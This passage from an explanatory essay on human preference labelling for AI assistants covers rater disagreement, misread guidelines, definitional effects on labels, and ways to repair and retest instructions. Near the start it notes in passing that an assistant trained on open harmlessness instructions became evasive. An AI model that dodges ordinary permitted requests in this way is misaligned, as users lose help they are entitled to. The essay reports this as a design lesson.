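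Anthropic's choice wasn't entirely consistent. Its researchers discussed hard cases with workers on Slack, which Coyne thinks made the workers' judgements less independent. They had also told workers to reward only honest answers, which fixed one part of the meaning. When the assistant became evasive, Anthropic rewrote its instructions on harmlessness. The designers apparently had a view of what "harmless" should cover, but recognised it only after seeing the results of the open instruction.

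Röttger and colleagues make a similar distinction between datasets that survey raters' beliefs and datasets that apply one belief consistently. They warn that if a team doesn't choose between these aims, its data will achieve neither. Coyne adds that the choice can differ from one question to the next. Whether extra flour makes a loaf denser is a matter of fact, but the company that makes the assistant largely decides its tone. Raters told to "choose the more helpful response" have to judge both kinds of question at once.

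### Sorting disagreements by cause

*Diverging Preferences* gives the most detailed list of causes of rater disagreement in preference data. It sorts disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by cause. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What raters disagreed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which meaning of an unclear prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
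| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The paper concludes that most disagreements come from individual taste, not raters' errors. But its categories describe the prompt and the responses, and none covers raters who read the instructions differently than the designers intended. When raters split over a long answer and a short one, their tastes may differ, or some may think the instructions mean they should reward coverage. The percentages are also rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same cases (kappa just under 0.6).

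*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a later survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotators. Misreadings fit under the task, where the survey lists unclear guidelines. It also separates systematic variation from random variation. This distinction helps to tell a different reading of the instructions from a careless mistake, but not from a value disagreement, which is just as systematic.

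The remedy depends on the cause of the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control when raters misunderstand the task, clearer wording when the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation about whose views to include when raters hold different values. Labels alone seldom show which cause applies, so someone has to ask the raters.

### Stating the intended reading and asking again

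A simple test is to tell the rater what the designers meant and ask for the judgement again. With the bread pair, an interviewer could say, "In this project, 'more helpful' means 'correctly solves the user's stated problem'. Which response would you choose now?" Here are three invented answers from raters who had chosen B, the warm one:

| Answer | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Then it's A. I thought you wanted the one people would enjoy." | Misreading | Correct the instructions |
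| "By that rule, A. But it's a bad rule, because a beginner who feels stupid gives up." | Value disagreement | Decide whether this view should count |
| "Still B. It solves the problem ten ways." | Missed the bad tip, or still counts tips | Ask about the tip |

One changed answer is weak evidence that a rater has adopted the intended reading, because people who see the same pair twice change their choice about 30% of the time anyway, and being asked the question suggests to them that their first answer was wrong. A better test is to give the rater about ten new separating pairs after the explanation. In the running example, a rater with the supportive reading matches the designers on about two of the ten, and one who has adopted the intended reading matches them on about eight. A rater who understands the rule but objects to it can also match them on eight, so the team has to ask separately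 which response the rater thinks is better.

The team should ask for that personal view before it explains the rule. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017), 56 people judged 20 German tweets about refugees. The 31 people who saw no definition called 40% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 18%. The other 25, who saw Twitter's definition above every tweet, called 33% hate speech and wanted to ban 33%, and they gave different answers to the two questions only 3.6% of the time.

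Ross and colleagues infer that people adjusted their own opinions to match the definition. Some may instead have reasoned that Twitter should enforce its own rule, since the definition came from its policy on banned conduct. Either way, a rater's agreement after hearing the official reading is weak evidence that they had no objection.

Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* describes the closest precedent for the test, a US telephone survey that asked 227 people ten questions about housing and purchases, then asked them again a week later. When the second interviewer could explain the terms, 22% of answers changed, compared with 11% when the interviewer couldn't. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have credited the explanations with twice their effect. After an explanation, the purchases people listed were also much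 more likely to fit the official definitions.

This supports using the test to find misreadings. It provides little evidence about value disagreements, because few people have strong feelings about what counts as a moving expense. A lab that tries the test on preference pairs should include a comparison group that judges the same new pairs without an explanation.

### When a clarification takes a side

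Sometimes the designers can't state the intended reading because they haven't settled on one. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy against "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether people may quote such language to teach about it. They also found a conversation in which an AI model suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters marked the conversation unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less marked it safe. If the designers write that home remedies count as medical advice, they adopt one group's view and turn the other group's labels into errors.

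An experiment on media bias measured how far such choices can move labels. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, randomly assigned definitions to 354 people, who rated news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. For "linguistic bias", all three definitions came from concepts in the research literature:

| What "linguistic bias" meant | Average rating |
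|---|---|
| Slanted choice of words | 3.77 |
| Grammar that manipulates who appears responsible | 3.40 |
| Demeaning labels for people | 2.97 |

The choice of definition also affected labels for the other three kinds of bias, but less strongly. Participants rated all 24 definitions about equally clear, so asking them whether the instructions were clear wouldn't have revealed that the definitions led to different labels. Even people given the same definition often disagreed about an article. For linguistic bias, their agreement (alpha) was only 0.17, so the definitions changed the averages but didn't produce stable labels for individual articles.

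A team that defines "helpful" faces the same kind of choice. It can reasonably put correctness before comfort, but it should record this as a decision, not as a wording correction. Röttger and colleagues point out that a belief written into guidelines is at least visible, so others can challenge it.

### Repairs and their measured effects

Rewriting instructions to make them longer doesn't necessarily make them better. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 people mark surgical instruments in images. Adding detailed descriptions, counterexamples and unusual cases to a minimal text did not significantly improve the results, although professional annotators had expected it to help. Wessel and colleagues found that longer definitions changed ratings for only one of their four kinds of bias. In the German study, showing people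 a definition didn't consistently improve agreement, and alpha stayed between 0.18 and 0.29.

Yet Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines produced far higher agreement than a short definition did, possibly because they settled disputed cases, whereas Wessel and colleagues deliberately added explanation that left the meaning unchanged. For the bread pair, adding "think carefully about what the user needs" probably wouldn't change a supportive reading, but adding "A reply with advice that makes the problem worse loses to one without, however kind it is" might change it.

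**Adding examples.** Longer text instructions had not helped, but adding pictures to them cut severe errors, meaning marks that missed the instrument entirely, by a median of 34% across the five groups of annotators. Most of the gain came on difficult images. For preference data, the equivalent would be an example pair of responses showing which one the designers chose and why. But examples can't easily supply missing knowledge. In Pradhan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy improved less for wolves and foxes, which workers had to know how to tell apart from dogs.

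People also copy features of the examples that designers didn't intend them to copy. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets built by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, which also appeared in about 61% of the items workers produced. In one task about the duration of events, "how long" appeared in every example and in 88% of the workers' questions. The pattern was much rarer when the instructions for two of the datasets contained no examples, which suggests that the examples caused much of the repetition.

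These workers were writing questions, whereas raters only choose between responses. But if the shorter reply wins in every worked example, raters could easily conclude that "helpful" means "short", so the winning replies should vary in length, warmth and format. Parmar and colleagues also suggest keeping a large pool of examples and showing each worker a different random sample.

**Splitting a criterion.** Coyne recommends replacing broad criteria with narrower ones, and notes that "helpfulness" can be broken down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the bread example, raters could say which reply solves the problem and, separately, which is kinder. The designers would then train a reward model on each answer and combine the scores:

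r = w_C·r_C + w_K·r_K,

where r_C and r_K are the scores for correctness and kindness and w_C and w_K are the designers' weights. Suppose A leads by 1.5 on correctness and B by 2 on kindness. With weights of 1 and 0.2, A wins by 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. Raters no longer have to guess how much kindness should count.

Even when raters label each quality separately, someone has to choose how to weight the labels, as Coyne acknowledges. Raters can also misread a label such as "solves the problem", and a pleasant tone may make a reply seem more correct. Coyne cites earlier work in which separate labels outperformed a single overall label but gives no figures, so the case for separate labels rests more on reasoning than on measured effects.

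**Letting raters ask.** The largest measured gains come from survey interviews. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, had 55 professional interviewers telephone 109 people, who answered 12 questions about fictional situations. Because official definitions determined the right answers, the researchers could measure whether people had understood the questions as intended. Half the situations were deliberately awkward, such as a receipt for a floor lamp when the question asked about furniture. These are the results for the awkward ones:

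| What interviewers could do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Give no explanation | 28% |
| Read out the definition when asked | 59% |
| Explain in their own words when asked | 55% |
| Read out the definition when asked, or when someone seemed to need it | 66% |
| Explain in their own words in either case | 87% |

Schober and Conrad first reported the 28% and 87% conditions in 1997. The other three conditions used different interviewers two years later, so comparisons with them are slightly less reliable. All the interviewers had about an hour of training on the definitions, which a vendor's support staff may not get.

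A help button would probably achieve less than these figures suggest, because people often don't realise that they need help. Even when interviewers could volunteer explanations, people asked for one in only 47% of the awkward cases. In a web version of the task, people clicked for a definition in 23% of such cases when they knew only that definitions were available, and in 83% when the instructions told them to check the definitions to be sure they had understood. A lab should therefore warn raters that "helpful" has a special meaning in the project, and have someone contact raters whose choices suggest they understand it differently.

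If several people answer raters' questions, they may give different explanations. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, tested a similar concern in a national face-to-face survey. Letting interviewers explain questions improved the answers without substantially increasing the differences between interviewers. But those questions had official definitions, and support staff who have no agreed definition of "helpful" may each teach raters their own.

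### Testing the repaired instructions

Any correction to the instructions can remove one misreading and introduce another. A rule that advice must be correct may lead raters to prefer the reply with fewer claims to check. A worked pair can lead them to prefer short replies, and a narrower question can lead them to ignore something the broader question covered. The team should therefore repeat the pilot with new pairs and, if possible, new raters.

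The new test should include ordinary pairs as well as pairs that separate the old misreading from the intended reading. If raters now choose the correct reply over the kind one but have also started to prefer curt replies when both are correct, the new instructions have overcorrected, and the separating pairs alone wouldn't show it.

Higher agreement after a repair can also hide a mistake by the designers. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers who worked hard to get annotators to agree on categories of television violence. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. Kraus and Kroll advise relying on people's ordinary understanding of subjective concepts rather than trying to define them exhaustively.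 This advice makes sense when raters are supplying evidence about what a community thinks. When raters are applying the designers' judgement on their behalf, the designers still need rules, but a conflict with raters' ordinary understanding can be a sign that a rule is wrong.

Training raters can hide mistakes in the designers' gold labels. Suppose some of those labels are wrong, and most untrained raters choose the better response on those pairs. The pairs will stand out in a pilot. But if the team first corrects raters against the gold labels, as OpenAI did in its 2020 summarisation project, most raters will learn to accept the faulty labels. Agreement will rise, but the team will have lost the clearest sign that the labels are wrong.

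Before giving raters any feedback, a team can guard against this by studying the labels they reject. It can also keep a small group that never sees the gold labels and ask its members to explain their objections. If the team trains the other raters to match its own judgement, it shouldn't later describe their labels as the public's preferences. Coyne warns that such descriptions can seem to shift responsibility for a model's harmful outputs to the raters, even though the designers have kept most of the control.
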